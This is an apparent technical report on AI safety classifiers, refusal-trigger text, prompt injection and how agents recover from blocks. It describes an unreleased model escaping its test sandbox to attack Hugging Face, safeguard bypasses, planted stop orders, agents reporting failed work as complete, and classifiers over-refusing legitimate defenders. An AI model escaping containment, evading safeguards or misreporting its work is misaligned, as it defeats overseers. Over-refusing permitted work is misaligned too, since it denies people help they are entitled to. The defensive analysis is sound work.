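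Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where an agent could do serious damage, such as on payment pages or pages for exporting data in bulk, so that harmless agents can use the rest of the site. In the longer run, the researchers would prefer a separate, authenticated channel in which a website tells agents what they may do. That would make it harder for someone who can only post comments to pose as the site's owner.

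### When the operator can choose the model

Protective uses of refusal triggers may all fail against someone who deliberately runs a harmful agent, because that person can choose a model that does not refuse. The KillBench results only partly support this concern. Removing the safety training made Qwen ignore the legal notice almost completely, but the direct order and AutoGuard still stopped it in more than a third of cases. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing safety training changes how a model responds to its user but not its tendency to follow instructions elsewhere in the context, so a model willing to do harm can still obey a third party's instruction to stop.

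But the operator has better options, such as changing the agent's instructions. With the hostile system prompt, the direct order stopped agents 8% of the time on average, down from 63% for ordinary agents, and AutoGuard stopped them 16% of the time, down from 57%. AutoGuard's slight lead in the overall average comes mostly from the agents with the hostile prompt, since the direct order did better on the ordinary ones. The operator could also switch to a model like Gemma, which rarely stopped for any of the texts, or filter the text out before the model reads it.

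TomWikiAssist's operator did the last of these after about twelve hours of searching, with no apparent wish to do harm. Wikipedia's administrators finally silenced the agent by revoking the account's right to edit its own talk page. This worked regardless of the model because Wikipedia's software enforced it without needing the agent's cooperation. Text on a page is more useful against operators who have not prepared for it, or when someone else has misled an honest operator's agent.

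Defenders who use AI to inspect malware have the same choice. If a comment about weapons stops Claude, a security team can give the file to one of the models that read Cohen's sample to the end, or to a conventional scanner. But the malware author has to guess in advance which model will read the file.

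## When does legitimate security or science work set off the safeguards?

Security staff have to read attack code to stop attacks, and vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A safeguard that reacts to dangerous subjects can therefore stop their work even when nobody has inserted text to trigger it. In July 2026, this happened to a company investigating a break-in.

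### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from that log.

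Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The company then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the affected passwords and keys, and separated real damage from decoys. They took hours to do work that usually takes days. Using its own computers also kept the attacker's data, and the access keys it referred to, inside the company.

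Hugging Face does not name the providers or say how many requests they blocked. Its wording suggests that classifiers blocked the requests, but it could also describe refusals by the models themselves.

Five days after the post, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was one of its own unreleased models. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills with its safeguards turned off. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

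Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### How often older models refused defenders

To estimate how often defenders run into refusals, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved all of this work. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

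| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
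| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Some of these rates are probably too high, because a program counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain either phrase, so the rate for malware analysis is especially doubtful. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the program found refusals in 50% of the same answers. The size of the overcount in the table is uncertain because those 200 answers were not typical of the full collection, of which the program flagged only 12.2%.

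The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as a defender's questions about an attack naturally do, rather than simply reacting to single words. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from attack-related words and statements of authorisation alone, they scored 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions from embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.83.

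Stating authorisation did not reduce refusals, and may have made them more likely. The models refused 50% of requests that contained both a statement of authorisation and an attack-related word, the highest rate, compared with 28.7% of requests with only the word. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make false ones.

People may also be more likely to mention their authorisation when a task looks dangerous, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, the researchers had a language model remove the statements of authorisation from the requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the rewriting could also change other things. In the published example, a student asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. The rewritten request changes a competition "try-out"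 to a "challenge", and training "cyber athletes" to improving skills. The researchers did not test rewritten requests that kept the authorisation, so they cannot separate the effect of removing it from the effect of the other wording changes.

The student in that example had a good reason to ask for the tool, but a burglar could have typed the same sentence. A statement of authorisation is just more text in the context, and the model cannot check it.

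Campbell and colleagues warn that refusals could cause more trouble for autonomous agents than for people, because a person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent might fail silently and report the job as complete. This is a prediction, since they studied only single questions to models without tools. More recent evidence suggests that separate classifiers now cause most of the stops. In Saebo and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Terra, the provider's filter stopped the agent far more often than the model itself refused.

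### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

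That figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, although a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called it a false-positive rate. The figure is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about biological or computer viruses. The same practitioner found that the safeguards triggered much more often in security work. Even routine terms, such as CVEs (catalogued software flaws), frequently sent a request to Opus 4.8.

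*It blocked us at 'hello'* mentions two stranger cases. One user said Fable 5 would not help edit a security architect's résumé, and an immunologist said it treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. These reports show that such blocks occurred, but not how often.

The fallbacks also affected people evaluating the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a tester who overlooked the fallbacks would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

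Anthropic normally told users when a fallback occurred, but it initially hid its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models. It estimated that these safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), the company later apologised and made the safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Someone who hits a hidden safeguard may blame the model's ability or their own prompt, and has no reason to look for a trigger.

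### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Many of these false positives were intentional. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also protects against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier will usually unblock only the harmless requests in the margin.

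Anthropic soon widened the blocks further. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, following a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic withdrew the model and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic said the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Developers fixing ordinary bugs were therefore more likely to lose access to the model partway through their work.

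Anthropic began by blocking almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that helpful and harmful research can involve the same steps. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that a broad classifier would let it release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one, though it would also block legitimate questions about biology. On this account, the immunologist's complaint about "cancer" describes a system working roughly as Anthropic intended.

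### What changed after the launch

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The change mostly helps people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

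The next version, Fable 5.1, had new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Some requests that the old classifier correctly blocked are now allowed, so the 60% figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to an Opus model.

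Both figures are reductions from a starting rate that Anthropic has not published, so they don't show how many false positives a security team or laboratory still encounters. They do show that the company can remove many false positives when it works on them.

OpenAI seems to have published no comparable figure for Codex. In Saebo and colleagues' test, the filter let the agent find and explain flaws but stopped some demonstrations and most exploits. OpenAI may intend the filter to stop exploits. But a developer may need a demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real and that the repair works, so blocking demonstrations can also interrupt defensive work.

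### Who bears the cost of broad safeguards

*The Safety Penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that broad safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage. According to Talos, attackers can choose a model with few restrictions or remove a model's safety training, while most security teams depend on commercial models whose safeguards they do not control. Each refusal delays the defender during an attack. Talos adds that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with commercial models, so defenders who accept the restrictions no longer get a much better model.

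Talos uses the Hugging Face case as its main example and says that switching models delayed the company's response. Some delay seems likely, but Hugging Face does not report one and stresses how much time the AI analysis saved. Talos is more convincing when it points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business. A hospital or school district could not easily set up such a model during a break-in.

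Cisco Talos still wants safeguards, but says in a later newsletter that each organisation should set its own, inside the program that runs its agents, and should be able to lift a particular one temporarily. Cisco needs this less than most companies because, according to its *Shields up*, it has worked with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

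The providers reply that the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, and that the strongest models can give attackers help they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. According to teiss, some analysts warned against using the Hugging Face case to argue for looser safeguards on American models.

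Much of the disagreement depends on whether an attacker could get the same help from another model. For the work in the Amazon report, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit demonstration. Blocking that work on Fable 5 therefore did little to stop attackers, but it made the model less useful for routine debugging. Anthropic's best defence of the block is that a wide safety margin protects against misuse of the model's more dangerous abilities.

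The log analysis at Hugging Face is a similar case, since GLM-5.2 could do it. The block gave the public little protection, but it also did limited harm once the company switched models. The argument for broad blocks is stronger when the best commercial model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can. Such tasks become fewer as open-weight models improve, so a block that made sense at a model's launch may stop being justified within months. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks the blocks prevent or how much defensive work they delay.

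### Verified access

Both companies now try to identify defenders before they send a request. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began with three levels of access, according to CyberScoop. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to it (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

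| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Looser safeguards on the company's strongest models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | No |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Yes |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | Yes |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Yes |
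| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems, such as power grids | Yes |

Verification addresses the problem that Campbell and colleagues found with stated authorisation. The provider checks identity documents or business records outside the conversation and attaches the result to the account, so the model doesn't have to guess whether a user is authorised from a sentence that anyone could have typed. An attacker also cannot gain verified status by planting a claim in a document.

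Daybreak Blue and Defense Access now cover work like Hugging Face's log analysis, so either might have prevented some of the blocks if the company had been approved before the break-in. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is slow during an attack. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but decisions currently take longer because of high demand. On many plans, an administrator must also assign the access to the right people after approval. In Codex, the Daybreak setting is off by default.

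An approved defender may also have to use a weaker model to get looser safeguards. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and several other recent models, and loosens them only on models such as GPT-6 Sol. It says it is working on extending Astra's looser safeguards to Blue customers. Both companies warn that some requests from approved users can still be blocked.

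Biologists have a separate route, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, the programme had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government.

### Work that verification does not cover

Some defenders will not qualify for verified access. Anthropic considers the laws of the country an organisation operates in, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both programmes cover internal work by default. A security firm using Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and OpenAI does not allow customers to use Daybreak access to serve outside users. The provider can also narrow or withdraw access, so verified access does not give defenders the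 control that Talos asks for. It also does not keep an attacker's data inside the defender's own systems, a benefit Hugging Face saw in GLM-5.2.

Looser safeguards make an account more valuable to thieves. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, might expose users' API keys for all three providers. Programs use these keys to identify their accounts. A thief who stole a verified account's key might also get its looser safeguards. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a physical security key. These rules make theft harder but add work for small teams and volunteers who maintain free software.

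A shorter-lived key does not help if an attacker hijacks the agent itself. An injected instruction reaches the model through the verified account's session, where the cybersecurity classifiers are less strict. Verifying who owns the account does not establish who wrote each passage in the context.

People outside security are unlikely to apply for Defense Access. Anthropic says that everyday secure development does not require verification, so the developer repairing the online shop would probably see no reason to seek it. The attack code in the bug report could still stop the session. If the shop had Defense Access, the cybersecurity classifier would be less likely to react to the report, and an attacker would find it harder to cause a block with that kind of text.

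The attacker could then write about a subject other than cybersecurity. Anthropic's programme for security professionals loosens its cybersecurity safeguards, but the malware comments described earlier concerned nuclear and biological weapons. A verified malware analyst could therefore open a file that the programme allows them to examine, and text about biology in that file could end the session.

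## How can an agent recover from a refusal without dropping its safeguards?

Better classifiers and verified access reduce mistaken stops but do not end them, so the program that runs an agent needs a way to recover. A sound recovery removes from the agent's context the text that caused the stop, runs the same safeguards on what remains, and tells the user what the agent left out. Turning off the check is a bad plan, and so is rewording the blocked text until the classifier accepts it, which is also how people search for jailbreaks. Nobody seems to have tested a sound recovery from start to finish, but providers and researchers have described most of its parts.

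### Recovering the online shop repair

Suppose the shop's program saves a checkpoint after every step, with a copy of the context, the edited files and a log of the tools it has run. At step 23, the agent opens the bug report that contains attack code. At step 24, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks the request.

The program first has to notice the block. Anthropic advises checking the stop reason rather than the category, which can be missing. An empty answer is also an unreliable sign, since the model sometimes ends a normal turn with one. A model refusal is harder to detect because it usually looks like an ordinary final message. The program can catch many of these refusals by testing the work instead of relying on what the agent wrote. If a test order still disappears, the repair is unfinished.

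Next, the program discards any partial output. It must not run a tool call that the block left unfinished, and it should check its log for calls that have already run. After a lost connection, for example, Claude Code does not resend a request if the model has already completed a tool call. Anthropic warns that resending could run the same call twice. If the shop's agent had just issued a refund to test the payment system, restarting without checking the log could issue another. A team analysing malware may want to save the partial output for a person to read, since it contained the warning in Cohen's tests, but the agent should not build on it.

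The program then looks for the text that caused the block. The newest addition to the context is the bug report, so the program can return to the checkpoint after step 22 and continue without it. If that works, the report was probably the cause. If the classifier blocks the request again, the program could run a binary search on the 22 earlier tool results, removing half of the remaining candidates each time, which would find a single cause in about five tries. But several passages may have contributed, and repeated attempts cost money and may look like probing the classifier. Removing a whole document is usually better than searching for the exact sentence.

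Recent Claude models return their private reasoning in encrypted form, and the program sends it back with each request. Each piece of reasoning is tied to everything that came before it, so Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* tells developers who remove injected text to also remove all the reasoning that follows it. The agent loses almost nothing if the classifier stops the repair at step 24, but if that happens at step 30, the agent loses its reasoning since it read the report and has to rely on its visible messages and the tool results.

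The bug report may still contain useful details, such as the time when orders began to disappear. The program can store the report separately and ask another model, which has no tools, to fill in a short form with the page affected, the symptom and the time. It leaves a neutral note in the main context that a safety block kept the agent from using the report. If the classifier also blocks the separate request, the form stays empty and a person reads the report.

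The agent can now resume after step 22, with its two edited files intact, and finish the fix. Its final message should tell the developer that the order system works, that a cybersecurity classifier blocked one bug report, and that nobody has checked whether the report describes a real flaw. Otherwise, the developer might close the report along with the fix.

An agent should not always restart automatically after it stops. If a monitor stopped it because of its actions, a person should review those actions first. If it stopped because of a notice forbidding changes to the payment code, the program should not simply delete the notice, which may be true. The agent can check the notice against records that a stranger cannot edit, as in Xiao's experiments, or ask the developer.

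### Why a stopped security check is incomplete

Suppose the shop's agent reviews a new software library before anyone installs it, and a passage in the library triggers a block that stops the review. The stopped review doesn't show whether the library is safe. If the program approves every library in which the agent reports no problem, an author can get a library approved by including a passage that blocks its review.

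Olejnik recommends recording such a case as "assessment incomplete" and using another method, such as a filter that doesn't rely on a language model. Programs that review many files should also keep them separate, so that one refusal does not stop the review of the rest.

A program can easily record a stopped check as a success. In Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, a refused request has the result type "succeeded", so the program has to read the stop reason to detect that the review is missing. Older versions of Claude Code passed a subagent's error message to the main agent as if it were the subagent's result. Newer versions report the failure or mark the partial output as incomplete.

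Treating a stopped check as incomplete means someone has to finish it. An attacker who submits a hundred files containing text that stops the check therefore creates a hundred reviews. The files stay out of use until those reviews are done, so the attacker causes a delay but doesn't get malware past the review.

### How fallback works

Fallback lets a task continue even if nobody can find the text that caused the block. In server-side fallback, Anthropic's system retries the task with another model within the same request. The developer can use the model Anthropic recommends for each policy area or list up to three models to try in order. For the Fable models, Anthropic currently uses Opus 4.8 after cybersecurity blocks and Opus 5 after blocks for biology or AI development.

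Only a classifier block triggers this fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, which a sudden wave of blocks can cause, the program receives the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly.

In client-side fallback, the developer's own program sends the request again. Anthropic's software library can do this automatically on any platform that offers Claude, and it sends later requests to the model that accepted. Developers can also write the retry themselves, which gives them the most control. Either way, they have to set up the fallback everywhere the program sends requests, including in any routine that resends them after a timeout.

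The handoff is simplest when the block comes before any output, as at step 24, because the fallback model just receives the same request. When the block comes partway through an answer and the program is streaming (receiving the answer as the model writes it), a server-side fallback lets the program keep the text already written, and the fallback model continues from there. If the program isn't streaming, Anthropic omits the partial answer in a server-side fallback, and the fallback model starts again without seeing it.

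On the next turn, the program sends back the interrupted answer but leaves out some parts:

| Part of the answer before the handoff | Keep or drop on the next turn |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Keep |
| The blocked model's reasoning | Drop |
| A call to a tool that the developer's program runs | Drop |
| A call to a tool that Anthropic runs, with its result | Keep |
| A call to a tool that Anthropic runs, without a result | Drop |
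| The marker of the handoff | Keep in the same place |

Suppose the first model wrote that it would now correct the order total and began a call to edit the file. The conversation keeps that sentence but drops the unfinished call, so the fallback model has to make the edit itself. A program that treated the sentence as proof of the edit would leave the bug in place.

The fallback model also has to work without the first model's reasoning from earlier steps, which Anthropic says none of the permitted fallback models can read. In the shop repair, Opus 4.8 would see the request, the tool results and the edits, but not the private reasoning behind them. If the first model had ruled out the database without writing that down, Opus 4.8 might investigate it again, or undo an edit whose purpose was unclear. If the program later switches back to the first model, that model can read both models' reasoning,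 provided the program kept the whole conversation.

An agent can reduce this loss by writing short notes on its decisions as it works. Instructions that ask for the model's full reasoning in these notes can themselves cause a block, but Anthropic says developers can still have Claude briefly explain an answer, give its evidence or list what it did.

The effect of switching to a weaker model probably depends on how much work remains and how hard it is. At step 24, the first model has already reproduced the bug and changed two files, so Opus 4.8 may only need to test and tidy the code. It might struggle if the remaining problem is a subtle conflict between two payments. Anthropic's fallback documents give no completion rates for tasks that switch models partway, so the developer should run the same tests whichever model finishes the task.

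Fallback keeps safeguards in place, because the second model has its own and can also refuse. But the bug report stays in the context, where it may mislead a less capable model more easily. If the program can identify and remove the report, it should do that and continue with the original model. Fallback is more useful when the cause is unclear or the task needs the blocked material.

### Reading untrusted text in a separate call

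A program can avoid much of this trouble by keeping untrusted text out of the main context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design with a privileged model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. If a customer's message contains an email address, the quarantined model finds it and the program stores it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the program send a receipt, without reading the address. An instruction hidden in the message cannot reach the privileged model, but it can still corrupt the data, for example by substituting another address.

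Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible version in *AgentSys*. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the result, does any follow-up work and returns only values that fit a fixed format, which ordinary code checks. On AgentDojo, this isolation alone reduced the success rate of hijacking attacks to 2.2%, and further checks reduced it to 0.8%. Without an attack, defended agents completed 64.4% of tasks and undefended agents 63.5%.

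Wen and colleagues also found that when injected text was not isolated, attacks succeeded more often the earlier the text arrived. In four-step tasks, they succeeded 61% of the time if the text arrived at the first step, 15% at the second, 6% at the third and never at the fourth. Text that arrives early influences more decisions, although the four groups of tasks may also have differed in other ways.

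These tests measured hijacking rather than refusals, but a block should affect only the worker that read the bug report, so the agent would lose one tool result instead of the whole session. This depends on what the worker returns, because a free-text summary can carry attack code into the main context, while a date or a yes-or-no answer cannot.

A forged notice is harder to exclude because it can fit the format, for example as an entry in a field for restrictions on the work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an agent may trust a subagent's output more than a raw tool result because it seems to come from inside the system. The subagent should therefore return the source with each claim, so that the main agent can identify the notice as third-party text.

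Isolation also takes extra model calls and can lose details that don't fit the format. Stricter designs fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares the agent's tool calls with such a plan, and no attack on the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against it. Its false-positive rate was negligible, but that doesn't show that the agent can complete its tasks. CaMeL also fixes the plan, and it completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that developers may have to write a separate policy for each task. It also cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them, so a defence that stops every attack in a fixed set may not stop new ones.

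### Telling a check where text came from

A safeguard can also treat text differently depending on who wrote it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier that checks the agent's actions reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that tools return or the agent's explanations. If text in the bug report leads the agent to upload the customer list, the classifier sees an upload that the developer never requested. It enforces limits that the developer has typed, but it never sees a forged note from the shop's owner.

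Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Including tool results and the agent's messages made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Without them, however, the classifier cannot check where a detail came from, such as whether a tool returned the number of a job the agent is canceling or the agent made it up.

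A block here does not end the session, so after a false positive the agent usually has to retry only once. Anthropic says this makes the errors tolerable in long tasks.

A classifier that looks for forbidden subjects cannot ignore tool results, because a user could put a forbidden request in a file and have the agent open it. But it could receive a label giving each passage's source, and be less strict about a stranger's attack code when the user has asked for a harmless repair. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this reduces mistaken blocks. In Steinberg and Gal's robot experiments, labelling the speakers did not reliably prevent false stops, but those labels went to the model itself, not to a separate classifier.

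### Screening documents before the agent reads them

A program can check each document a tool fetches before it enters the agent's context. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a detector that scores text for risk and rejects it if the score reaches a threshold. Claude Code instead adds a warning to suspicious text and still lets the agent read it.

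A warning may keep the agent from obeying an order to stop, but it does not prevent a classifier block, because the attack code still enters the context. Rejecting the bug report prevents both problems, but the agent also loses the report's genuine description of the symptom.

Evidence for the warnings is limited. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which combines the warnings with the action classifier. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the test could show little improvement. The test also measured only harmful actions and did not count how often agents abandoned their tasks.

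Screening delays every tool result, though a small, fast model can do it. It also produces false positives, which made agents fail many tasks in the tests of filters on AgentDyn and of Debenedetti and colleagues' detector. Withholding one document and telling the agent what is missing should do less harm than ending the task, but the agent will still fail if the task depends on that document.

### Using checkpoints to find the cause

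Checkpoints can show which text changed an agent's behaviour. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's state whenever a tool returns text. Before the agent's next action takes effect, the system replays the decision from the saved state, varying the user's request and the tool's text. The replayed actions have no outside effects. If the agent proposes to send an email only when the document contains certain instructions, those instructions probably caused it. The system removes them, keeps the useful facts and lets the agent continue.

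No attack succeeded on AgentDojo in tests with three models and three kinds of attack. The agents completed an average of 76.1% of tasks under attack, and the gain over the best competing defence ranged from 1.8 to 7.6 percentage points. The false-positive rate on harmless tasks was 2.1% to 5.2%.

Zhang and colleagues designed the system to catch unauthorised actions, so it might not detect a document that only makes the agent stop. But the shop's program could use the same comparison after a refusal. If the agent keeps working without the bug report but stops with it, the report is the likely cause. Each comparison takes extra model calls, and restoring a checkpoint does not undo an email or payment that the agent has already sent.

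### When to ask a person

People often approve dangerous actions when a program asks for approval too often. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. But Claude Code's real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

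The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to decide. After a block, the shop's program could show the developer the author and link of a particular bug report and ask whether to continue the repair without it. The developer may take hours to answer, so the agent should meanwhile continue with work that does not depend on the report.

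### Whether to halt or continue when a check fails

A safety check can fail because of an overloaded server, a timeout or a block on the check itself. If the agent then continues without a verdict, an attacker can get around the check by making it fail, as the unreviewed payment in Zhou and colleagues' shopping test showed. The attacker can also stop the agent by making the check fail if any failure halts the whole session.

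For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means blocking the action, and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. Claude Code likewise denies an action if its classifier gives no verdict, but lets the agent continue with other work. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, the turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

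Sometimes a separate safety filter blocks the auto mode classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Anthropic says retrying will not help, since the same content will trigger the filter again. Claude Code denies the action but tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. Earlier versions sent the same message as when the classifier judges an action unsafe, and counted the denial towards the limit at which auto mode pauses.

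Claude Code handles information less strictly than actions. The main agent still receives a subagent's report if the classifier is unavailable to review the subagent's work, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

The same principle applies to the online shop. Edits to files in the working folder are easy to reverse, and Anthropic normally allows them without a classifier check. The agent can therefore finish the repair on a separate copy of the code while the checks are down, but it should not install the new version on the live shop, email customers or issue refunds until the checks work again.

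### What developers should measure

Developers should count model refusals, classifier blocks, monitor pauses and missing verdicts separately, because a single refusal rate cannot show what needs fixing. They should also record whether the newest text came from the user, a tool or memory. Some cases will be hard to classify because Anthropic's documents differ on whether a model's own refusal can have the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic says it can in a guide to Fable 5 billing. If a refusal has no category, the program should record its source as unknown.

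Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then raising an alert if the two totals differ. Sticky routing, which sends later requests straight to a fallback model, can hide failures in these totals. Suppose a classifier refuses 40 requests and fallback models answer only 30 of them. If sticky routing adds 15 more fallback answers, the log will show 45 answers for 40 refusals, even though ten refused requests remain unanswered. The program should instead match each refusal to its own fallback answer.

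Developers should also measure how often an agent completes its task under attack, which AgentDojo calls utility under attack, and compare that with how often it completes clean tasks. The attacks should include forbidden subjects, false alerts and orders to stop, as well as attempts to steal data. The tests should also include some genuine holds that the agent should respect.

Testers should also give the agent harmful requests with the recovery procedure on and then off. If the agent completes more of them with recovery on, the procedure is helping people get past the safeguards. An agent that performs security checks should never record a stopped check as passed.

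Recovery time should be measured from when the agent stops to when it makes correct progress beyond its last good step, because a fallback model can reply within seconds and then spend an hour repeating old work. The slowest recoveries matter as well as the typical one. TomWikiAssist's operator took twelve hours to find the cause of its failure, and a log linking the first failed run to the page the agent had just opened might have saved most of that time.
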